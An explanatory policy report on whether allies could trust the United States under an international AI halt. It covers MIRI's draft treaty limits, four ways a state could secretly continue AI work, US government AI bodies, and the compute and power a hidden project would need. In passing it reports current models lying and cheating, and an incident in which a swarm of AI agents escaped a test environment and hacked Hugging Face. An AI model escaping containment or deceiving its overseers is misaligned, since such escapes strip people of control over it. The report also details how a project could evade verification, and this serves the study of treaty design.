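# Would allies trust the United States to keep an AI halt? Secret continuation and the transparency needed to rule it out

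## What would a halt forbid, and what would count as secretly continuing?

An AI halt is a proposed agreement between states to stop making general artificial intelligence more capable, while people keep the systems they already use. No such agreement is in force, but researchers and campaign groups have drafted several. The most detailed draft would be led by the United States and China, because companies in those two countries build most of the strongest models. American allies such as Britain, Germany, Japan or South Korea would then depend on an American promise. Some might suspect Washington of *secret continuation*, which means that a government continues forbidden AI work, or knowingly lets others continue it, after promising to stop. How reasonable that suspicion would be depends on what the promise covers.

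### Frontier AI and the case for stopping it

Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. The core of such a model is a set of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through *training*, in which computers process enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's answers. A long first stage, called pre-training, gives the model its general abilities. Later stages, called post-training, refine it for particular uses. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called *inference* and does not change the weights.

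The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP. Frontier runs need thousands of specialised chips. More operations tend to produce a more capable model, but so do better training methods, which get more out of each operation. A halt therefore has to deal with both.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants development to stop. They point out that nobody can set a model's goals by editing its weights, or say with certainty why it made a particular choice. They see the lying and cheating documented in current models as evidence that developers have not solved *alignment*, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people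 intend. People can live with such failures in today's models, but in a superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at all kinds of mental work, the same failures could permanently end human control. Scher and colleagues also expect the last step to superintelligence to be quick, because artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across all kinds of mental work, could do AI research itself. Superhuman systems might follow within months or a few years.

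Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They argue that governments tolerate no such risk anywhere else, and that a halt would also reduce the risk of mass unemployment, misuse and war. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that AI that could wipe out humanity is in no country's national interest.

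Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, disagrees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build AI safely. The disagreement bears on trust because a government could sign a halt while half believing Amodei, and would then have more reason to keep some AI capability in reserve. MIRI's *The Coalition* describes a plausible start in which either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has only enough doubt to hesitate.

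### The MIRI draft

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has fifteen articles and relies mainly on limits on the size of training runs. It bans new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state must report the plan beforehand and open the training code and data to inspectors. Two inspectors on site, one American and one Chinese, must then both approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. A tighter cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which the draft defines to include any further training of a model that predates the agreement.

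These limits are well below the frontier. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum the draft would allow. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement estimates that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, the first being GPT-4. The draft would therefore limit new training to a smaller scale but leave the larger existing models in use. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by saying that nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and that each year better methods produce more capable models from the same amount of compute.

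A second limit bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, whatever chips supply it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit follows from how long a large training run would take on that much hardware. One H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses, so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes two years without a pause. At half of peak speed, which is closer to what real training achieves, it takes four.

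| Training computation | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s at half of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 15 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, new model | Report, approval and monitoring | 15 days to 4 years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, post-training | Illegal | More than 5 months |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP, any model | Illegal | More than 4 years |

The hardware limit is therefore effective against large new models but weaker against post-training. On the arithmetic alone, a group could take an existing model past the 10²³ cap in about five months, using a cluster that no inspector visits.

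The draft also restricts research, because better training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computation needed falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, it would have fallen 81-fold (3⁴). A capability that once took a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, barely above the level at which monitoring starts. The restrictions therefore cover methods that make general models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading one training run over many places. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and industrial automation stay legal. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but defend it here as the only way to keep the other limits from weakening over time.

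An Executive Council governs all this, and its only members at the start are the United States and China. It decides by consensus, and each member can veto what the agreement's technical body does. Other states can join the council later if the members agree, but Britain, Japan and Germany would begin without a seat. The mistrust that Scher and colleagues plan for is between the United States and China, and they expect each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

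### Plans in which some countries stop first

Other plans do not wait for China. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for avoiding human extinction from AI, has three phases. In Phase 0, countries immediately adopt laws and set up national institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 adds international institutions to keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states or rogue development. Phase 2 develops the science of building powerful AI that people can control. The division between national and international steps is not quite clean, since *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of the plan, counts a treaty among the means of enforcing the 20-year moratorium in Phase 0, along with national agencies and oversight of companies. In ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, individual nations also pass the measures at home first, then build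 enough agreement and pressure for a treaty.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants the restraint to begin before the treaty. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

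Scher and colleagues object that a partial halt would gain little time. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. This also affects trust within a halt among like-minded states. Their strongest rival would remain outside and keep working, so the coalition leader would always have a reason to keep a hidden reserve. No Chinese inspectors would be in American data centres to look for one, so the allies would have to check for themselves. This is an inference from how the plans are designed, since none has been tried.

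### Four kinds of secret continuation

Under any of these plans, a government could secretly continue by hiding a training run, doing forbidden research that needs few chips, using existing models to improve AI, or keeping or refining unreleased models. These four methods differ in how much hardware they need and in how clearly the MIRI draft forbids them.

The most obvious breach is a hidden training run. A government, or a company acting with its knowledge, could train a large model at a data centre that the state has not declared to inspectors, or use a declared one and lie about the work. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training over the limits aims at superintelligence, so a violator cannot excuse a run by claiming another purpose. It also counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, to stop operators from evading the limits by splitting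 a run among many small groups of chips. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but warned that governments might build them once they understood how AI could increase their power.

Forbidden research leaves much less evidence. A small team could invent a training method that needs less computation, test it on models under 10²² FLOP, where nobody has to report anything, and save the result until the halt ends. The gains can be large and sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability about sevenfold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Skilled people are the scarce resource in such work. Scher and colleagues put their number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough that interviews and whistleblowers might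 reveal what a count of chips would miss.

Using existing models to improve AI is the form of continued development that has changed most since MIRI wrote its draft. The draft aims to stop development before AI can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once such a system exists, a halt has to control inference as well as training, by more invasive means. Such a system may already exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The draft requires monitored sites to show that their chips are not used for forbidden research, but a data centre where a model designs training methods may look, from outside, much like one where the same model writes software for customers.

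Even well-placed observers find this hard to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, studied the question from inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both METR's evaluators and Anthropic's own researchers remained significantly uncertain about what it showed overall. An ally looking for the same activity in a country that wanted to hide it would know far less.

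Unreleased models pose a different problem because they would already exist when the halt began. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that companies often run models internally long before releasing them. A government could leave such a model out of its declarations, let its agencies use it and keep improving it. The draft covers further improvement through the 10²³ cap and the duty to report anything above 10²². But MIRI's summary of the fifteen articles includes no duty to hand over or delete a finished model, so possession alone might be lawful. A real treaty would have to settle which models states must declare. Without such a rule, the United States could comply with the agreement and its allies could still feel cheated.

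Some conduct that would alarm allies is not secret continuation. A state may leave openly after giving the 12 months' notice the draft requires, during which the other members can take steps to ensure that it keeps no capacity to build superintelligence. A state may also break the rules openly, for which the draft provides sanctions and, as a last resort, force. Or a company might train a forbidden model without its government's knowledge. The government would then have failed in its duty to prevent the training run, but it would not have deceived anyone. An ally that discovered the run would struggle at first to tell whether the government had known about it.

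Much AI work would also remain legal. People could keep using existing models, and companies could train small ones freely. The technical body could authorise runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for safety tests, medicine or self-driving vehicles, though it would supervise them and the council could veto them. A busy American data centre would therefore not be enough by itself to show that the United States was breaking the halt.

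### Where things stood in December 2026

No countries have agreed to a halt. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his November essay, but a hotline would not limit anyone's AI training. The existing restraint comes from companies and is much milder than a halt.

The call for a slowdown began with Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, as Gibson reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). Within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. One cause was an incident in the summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a contained test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei said explicitly that "pacing" the frontier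 does not mean halting training or technical progress. The plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

Connor Martin, the Council's expert, compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself at all and observes that the company proposing the slowdown was also winning the race. An ally could likewise ask why the United States should police itself.

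The most concrete act of restraint was Anthropic's decision to put off training its next model, which Amodei disclosed on November 30, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, according to the passage StanislavKrym reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Research continued meanwhile, so Lifland's group estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure it thinks is slightly too low.

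The same forecasting model predicts a larger effect from another of Anthropic's measures, a trial rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. It estimates that following this rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. These estimates are highly uncertain, but they suggest that much of the progress would continue under a halt that stopped large training runs without covering research and inference.

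Outsiders check some of what the companies promise. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting employee-like access, and that the non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also doing evaluations. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised in September.

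The evaluators work by agreement with the companies they examine, and they mainly assess safety. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. METR could publish its overall conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's assessment appeared 25 days before Amodei announced the training delay, and the public evidence for the delay is his own statement.

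## Has the United States planned a government project to build AGI?

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an official body in Washington, urged Congress to set up a government programme to win a race to AGI. It modelled the proposal on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. American AI companies began to promise restraint about two years later, in the autumn of 2026. British or Japanese officials who suspect that the United States wants AGI for itself can still cite the proposal. But none of the bodies that Congress and the White House have since set up has orders to build AGI.

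### What the Commission proposed

Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security and report on it every year. It can recommend laws, but Congress is free to ignore its advice. ThePrint noted in 2024 that the Commission was known for hawkish proposals.

All 12 members voted to approve USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), after six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses and several briefings, some classified. The members marked ten of their 32 recommendations as the most important and put the one on AGI first. The vote covered the whole report, so it does not show how many members would have backed the AGI programme on its own.

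Under the proposal, Congress would "establish and fund" a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The executive branch would get the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give the AI industry's products a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others. An American chip company short of stock would therefore have to serve the AGI programme first, even if allied customers had ordered earlier.

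The Commission did not give a budget or say whether the work should be secret or who should control the finished system, and it gave allies no part in the project. In the same chapter, it recommended that the United States lead in quantum technology "along with key allies and partners", but for AGI it wrote only of "U.S. AGI leadership". The difference may be an accident of drafting, but an ally might still notice it, particularly Britain, which sent scientists to the Manhattan Project and lost access to the results soon after the war.

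Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who proposed the idea to the other members, described a less dramatic scheme to Axios (2025). He said it would have to consist of contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had also worked through contracts with industry. ThePrint reported that another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, gave quicker permits for data centres as an example of how government and companies might work together. The phrase "Manhattan Project-like" thus covered anything from a national crash programme to faster permits.

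### The evidence for a race

USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that supports the proposal, put the United States ahead of China in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind the world's leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67% of the global cloud market, compared with roughly 8% for China's three largest providers. The chairman of Alibaba, one of those three, had said that Chinese companies were at least two years behind in AI.

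China's trajectory in AI worried the commissioners. Its government had planned since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its state-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion in a decade. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models. The commissioners expected that whichever country first secured a lead in such technologies would shift the balance of power in its favour.

None of this shows that China was trying to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely made that objection in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* on the day the report came out. Helberg had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but Lovely found that the nearly 800-page report mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States race to build it. China's 2017 plan sets targets for the size of its AI industry, which Lovely read as ordinary growth ambitions. He compared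 the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

Lovely did not rule out that China was racing, but later testimony suggests it was not. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and that AGI is not their goal.

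Kuiken answered this kind of objection by telling Axios that Americans should assume China might surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they had thought. On that view, a lack of evidence is no reason to hold back. The Commission reasoned the same way about quantum computing a year later. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) presumed that China was racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and was probably concealing where its most advanced work took place.

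The United States uses this method to judge its rivals, so it should not be surprised if its allies apply it to Washington. An ally that did so would see a country with a strong motive and most of the necessary chips, and would presume a hidden project without waiting for proof.

### What Congress did next

Congress did legislate on AGI, but to set up a committee rather than a project to build it. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the secretary of defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported before the act passed that senior military leaders would sit on the committee and study what AGI and other advanced AI would mean for the armed forces.

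According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the secretary had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, which must meet every quarter. The committee must assess where AI is heading, analyse the risks and what adversaries are doing, and write policies for adopting the technology. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, who reviewed the act's AI provisions, add that the committee will shape the Pentagon's policy on evaluating and governing AGI and on reducing its risks.

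These tasks involve study and policy. They show that the Pentagon expects AGI to matter to it, but an ally could have guessed that. A committee that works out how the armed forces would adopt AGI might also start lobbying for them to have it. But a ministry that intended to keep a halt would also need to understand AGI, if only to recognise violations by others.

The Commission seems to have moved on to other priorities. It published its latest report on 18 November 2026 with 30 recommendations, ten of them marked as most important. The Chinese-language summary in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) includes security reviews for Chinese AI models in sensitive American uses, and a rule that exporters of advanced chips to China must show that the sales do not take capacity America needs. The summary does not mention an AGI programme. However, two people who defended the idea in the Axios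 interview now lead the Commission. Kuiken is vice chair, as USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) shows, and Randall Schriver is chair.

A suspicious ally would worry more about the Commission's eighth recommendation of 2025 than about any of these. The recommendation concerns competition with China in advanced technology, and the Commission put it in a classified annex. It may have nothing to do with AI, but allied governments cannot tell from the public text, and Washington could settle the question only by showing them the annex.

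### The Genesis Mission

A year after the Commission, the White House made its own comparison with the Manhattan Project. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a national effort meant to match the project in urgency and ambition. The Energy Department, which runs the government's national laboratories, is to build a platform that connects the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to AI models made for particular sciences, AI agents that test hypotheses, and robotic laboratories. The mission is meant to speed up research in fields including biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials and semiconductors, and building AGI is not among its aims.

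Funding for the Genesis Mission has been modest so far. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and investments of more than $320 million in shared computing, scientific models and automated laboratories. It named 26 scientific and technical challenges in February 2026, and the next month it offered research teams $293 million to work on them. The leading AI companies spend far more than this on computing. To use the mission as cover for a frontier training programme, a government would need much more money from another source.

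The Genesis Mission could still complicate a halt. MIRI's draft agreement leaves narrow scientific AI legal, so most of the mission's work could continue after the United States had signed. Some of it would take place at three Department of Energy laboratories that design nuclear weapons and have long experience of keeping secrets. Allies would see a large government AI platform running lawfully on computers that few foreigners can get near, and they would have to decide when a model trained on many sciences stops being narrow. A halt agreement would therefore need to settle in advance how the United States declares the mission's computers and who may inspect them, even though none of this suggests bad faith today.

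### The Super Intelligence Force

The third body, the "Super Intelligence Force", has the most alarming name. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies the week before, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. It is a task force, and "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). A foreign reader might still take it for a unit that builds superintelligence.

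The task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Consulting such a wide range of groups would be unusual for a secret weapons project.

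By 16 October the task force had a charter and had held its first meeting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force told AI companies to report incidents, including AI systems going rogue, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The 120 days end in the first half of February 2027; the exact date depends on which day in October they began.

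An ally would probably focus on the choice of leader. Clayton oversees the American intelligence agencies, which would be among the most eager users of any AI that the government kept back, and which would know how to hide it. But a president who wanted a serious assessment of the risks might also choose Clayton, because the same agencies watch foreign AI programmes and are used to handling secret evidence about dangerous technology.

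### Should a state build AGI?

Supporters of a state project believe that somebody will build AGI soon and that the first to have it will gain a great advantage, so they conclude that the United States should be first. Asked whether people might lose control of such a system, Kuiken told Axios that most people would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government. Kuiken admitted that there were risks along the way and said that the country would have to confront them. This reply addresses who should own AGI but gives no reason to think that the owner could control it. Supporters of a halt want one because they doubt that anyone could.

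A more practical argument for a state project is that large AI models need enormous amounts of electricity, and only governments can quickly clear the way for new power lines and data centres. The companies that would be paid to carry out the project also have a financial interest in it. ThePrint noted that OpenAI was asking for more government funding for AI in November 2024. An American government that later signed a halt would have to disappoint these companies as well as the hawks.

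State control could in principle make AI safer. A single public project would end the rivalry among American companies, each of which is afraid to slow down alone. It would also be easier to protect from theft than several firms with thousands of employees, and inspectors would have fewer places to visit. But it would shift the rivalry to states, which have armies and are better than companies at keeping secrets.

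Some American strategists want the United States to make preparations even if it does not race to build AGI. In August, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advised the United States to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China succeeds first (CNAS, 2026). These recommendations come from outside government, but they show allies how a careful official might think during a halt. To be ready to copy a rival's AGI at short notice, a state needs people who could nearly build one themselves.

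Critics of a state project doubt that it would bring the security its advocates promise. In a comment that Lovely reprinted in Obsolete, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked what the United States would do after winning. If it reached AGI a year before China, Beijing would then know that AGI was possible and could copy or steal much of the method. Washington would have one year to attack China's programme, buy China off or think of something better, and Gwern saw no sign that the advocates of racing had chosen. Without a plan, Gwern argued, winning would mainly start the race in earnest.

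Gwern also pointed out that the Manhattan Project continued after it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival programme. This may be the most worrying part of the analogy for the allies in a halt. A large project acquires staff and budgets, and the people in it can find new reasons to go on when the original one disappears. If Washington had built a state AGI programme before a halt, China's agreement to stop would remove the programme's original justification but would not by itself end it.

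Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would not let such a project finish. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time headed the AI data company Scale AI. They reason that if America came close to superintelligence, China would expect either that the Americans would keep control of it and could dominate China, or that they would lose control and China would share in the disaster. Either way, Beijing would have reason to stop the project. It could place spies in the laboratories or use cyberattacks to ruin training runs, and as a last resort it could strike the data centres, which are too large to hide well. A state that foresees this should therefore not start. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between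 nuclear powers.

The argument is strongest for projects a rival can easily see, such as a huge new data centre in the desert, and weaker for forbidden research that needs few chips or looks like ordinary business. Sabotage may also only delay a project. A rival that is unsure how far the work has got could strike too late, or strike something harmless and start a war.

An ally could take some comfort that China would be looking for the same hidden project, but it would then be relying on Chinese spies to hold the United States to the halt. And if American companies had placed part of the project's computing in data centres in the ally's own country, those data centres would be targets too.

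### How much an ally should read into it

The Commission's proposal shows that the United States has a motive for secret continuation and that respectable people in Washington have argued for acting on it. The 12 members approved the report unanimously, and two of the idea's defenders now lead the Commission. But they proposed a race openly, and the proposal broke no promise, because no halt was in force and the United States had not agreed to stop. Advocates who planned to deceive America's allies would hardly have put their plan at the top of a published report.

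The Commission's proposal should make an ally only slightly more suspicious of the United States, as a rough calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose the German government thinks there is a 10% chance that the United States would cheat on a halt, which is odds of 1 to 9. Learning of the proposal should raise that estimate only to the extent that such a proposal is more likely in a country that would cheat than in one that would not. Honest democracies produce hawkish reports too, so suppose the proposal is one and a half times as likely in a country that would cheat. The odds become 1.5 to 9, and the probability rises to about 14%. Secret funding for a large training run after the halt had begun would be much stronger evidence. If such funding were ten times as likely in a country that would cheat, discovering it instead would raise the probability from 10% to about 53%.

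The institutions deserve more attention than the rhetoric. If Congress had granted the contracts and the DX rating, the United States would have had a funded AGI programme when a halt began, and allies could have asked to watch it being dismantled. As things stand, they would have to ask about a Pentagon committee, a science platform in the national laboratories and a task force under the intelligence director. Two of those bodies are due to report early in 2027. If either recommends that the government build AGI, the idea will have the support of officials who might carry it out, not just of an advisory commission, and an ally would have good reason to raise its estimate.

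## How much computing power would a hidden American project need, and could it stay secret?

A hidden American project could exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft with little more than 1,000 chips, too few for outsiders to find reliably. Training a model at frontier scale would take tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town uses. The American government could probably keep the purpose of such a site secret for a year or two, but it would struggle to hide the building. It could avoid much of that problem by using a data centre that everyone already knew about.

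### The American share of the world's chips

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. The newest estimate, from October 2026, is in *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI used customs records to trace where chips had gone and found that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

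An older estimate, from *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), is almost the same. It put about three-quarters of the performance of known clusters in the United States in May 2025, and 15% in China. The list of clusters was compiled from research papers, news articles and company announcements, and covered only 10 to 20% of the world total. It would leave out a secret site, because nobody would have announced it. The customs estimate would probably count the site's chips as they entered the country, but would not show where they went next.

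The American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That figure includes their chips abroad and excludes chips in the United States owned by others, so its closeness to the 72% is a coincidence.

A halt would need one declaration of chips by location and another by owner, because a data centre's location determines which officials can enter it, while its owner controls how it is run. German officials with a warrant can enter a data centre that Microsoft runs in Germany, but not one in Virginia. Some American computing will also be abroad in countries that are not close allies. Epoch AI lists a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and operate with several American companies. The host of such a campus can see how much electricity it uses, but cannot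 easily tell what a customer in California is running on it.

Pilz and colleagues found that private companies' share of AI computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The largest known public-sector machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus, the largest known company cluster at the time. A sizable secret government project would probably have to buy or borrow its chips from companies.

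### How big the project would have to be

In training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak speed. At that rate, a thousand H100s would take about a month to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft allows. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 125 times the size of the one that produced DeepSeek-R1, would take 100,000 H100s a little under five months. At 2025 prices, those 100,000 chips would cost around $3 billion, not including the building to house them.

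Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so 100,000 would be 0.5% of the total. The power figures in the table below use an estimate from Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) that each H100 needs about 1 kilowatt including its share of the server, and about 1.6 kilowatts with cooling included.

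| Training run | H100s | Time | Power | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP (the draft's cap on post-training) | 100 | 1 month | 0.16 MW | 0.0005% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft's cap on any run) | 1,000 | 1 month | 1.6 MW | 0.005% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, done slowly | 20,000 | 2 years | 32 MW | 0.1% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, done fast | 100,000 | 5 months | 160 MW | 0.5% |

The fast version of the large run would need as much power as about 130,000 average American households, which use about 1.2 kilowatts each. The newest liquid-cooled servers would cut the run's power needs by almost half.

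The slow version makes sense only under a halt. In an open race, anyone who starts a two-year run will lose to a rival who starts later with better chips and methods. Parshall uses a formula for the longest run worth starting, in years:

T = 1 / (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

The three terms are the yearly logarithmic growth rates of computing power per dollar, the efficiency of training methods, and spending. For a halt like MIRI's, Parshall takes annual growth of 6%, 50% and 3% from earlier work, which gives a limit of 1/0.49, or about two years, for a training run. If methods kept improving threefold a year, as they do today, that term alone would limit a run to 11 months. A halt that slowed everyone else's progress would therefore let a cheat use fewer chips for longer. Parshall thinks 20,000 H100s could even perform 10²⁷ FLOP in two years, but that assumes each chip does about twice as much useful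 work as in the table.

Whether a training run breaks the agreement depends on the limits the agreement sets. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set limits. MIRI's is the strictest. Another proposal's ban starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* and one other plan ban only runs above 10²⁷. Under *A Narrow Path*, the large run in the table would need a licence but would not be banned. Under such a plan, an ally would have less to look for, because a cheat would need a bigger site, but the plan would also allow much more capable models to be trained.

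The final training run is only part of a project, because developers first have to find out what works. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. In 2025 the company split its computing about equally between research and development and serving its users. It had roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents by December, so research and development may have been using 850,000 of them. A hidden project would need about 4% of the 2025 world stock and around a gigawatt of power to match that pace.

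But a hidden project might not need to match OpenAI's pace. It would start with the methods, data and finished models that American companies had when the halt began, and the other parties would have stopped. An agency could make a somewhat better version of a model it already had with far less hardware than it would need to train the next generation from scratch.

Better methods would reduce all these computing requirements. If a halt's research ban held efficiency gains to 50% a year, then after four years the 5 × 10²⁶ run would take a fifth of the computation, and 20,000 chips could finish it in five months. If methods kept improving threefold a year, about 1,200 chips could finish it in the same time. They would need around 2 megawatts, about as much as a large hospital. A small secret team would find it hard to improve its methods that fast because it would have few chips for experiments.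 But it could collect ideas from published research and from colleagues abroad who didn't know they were helping a secret project.

### Could the chips go missing from the count?

Outside estimates are too rough to show that 100,000 chips are missing. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Its range for OpenAI alone at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, and the gap between those figures is more than nine times the size of the project in the example. The number of chips in use is even less certain. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI thinks between 12 and 16 million were running, depending on how long buyers take to install them. That would leave 4 to 8 million in warehouses, on lorries or in half-finished buildings.

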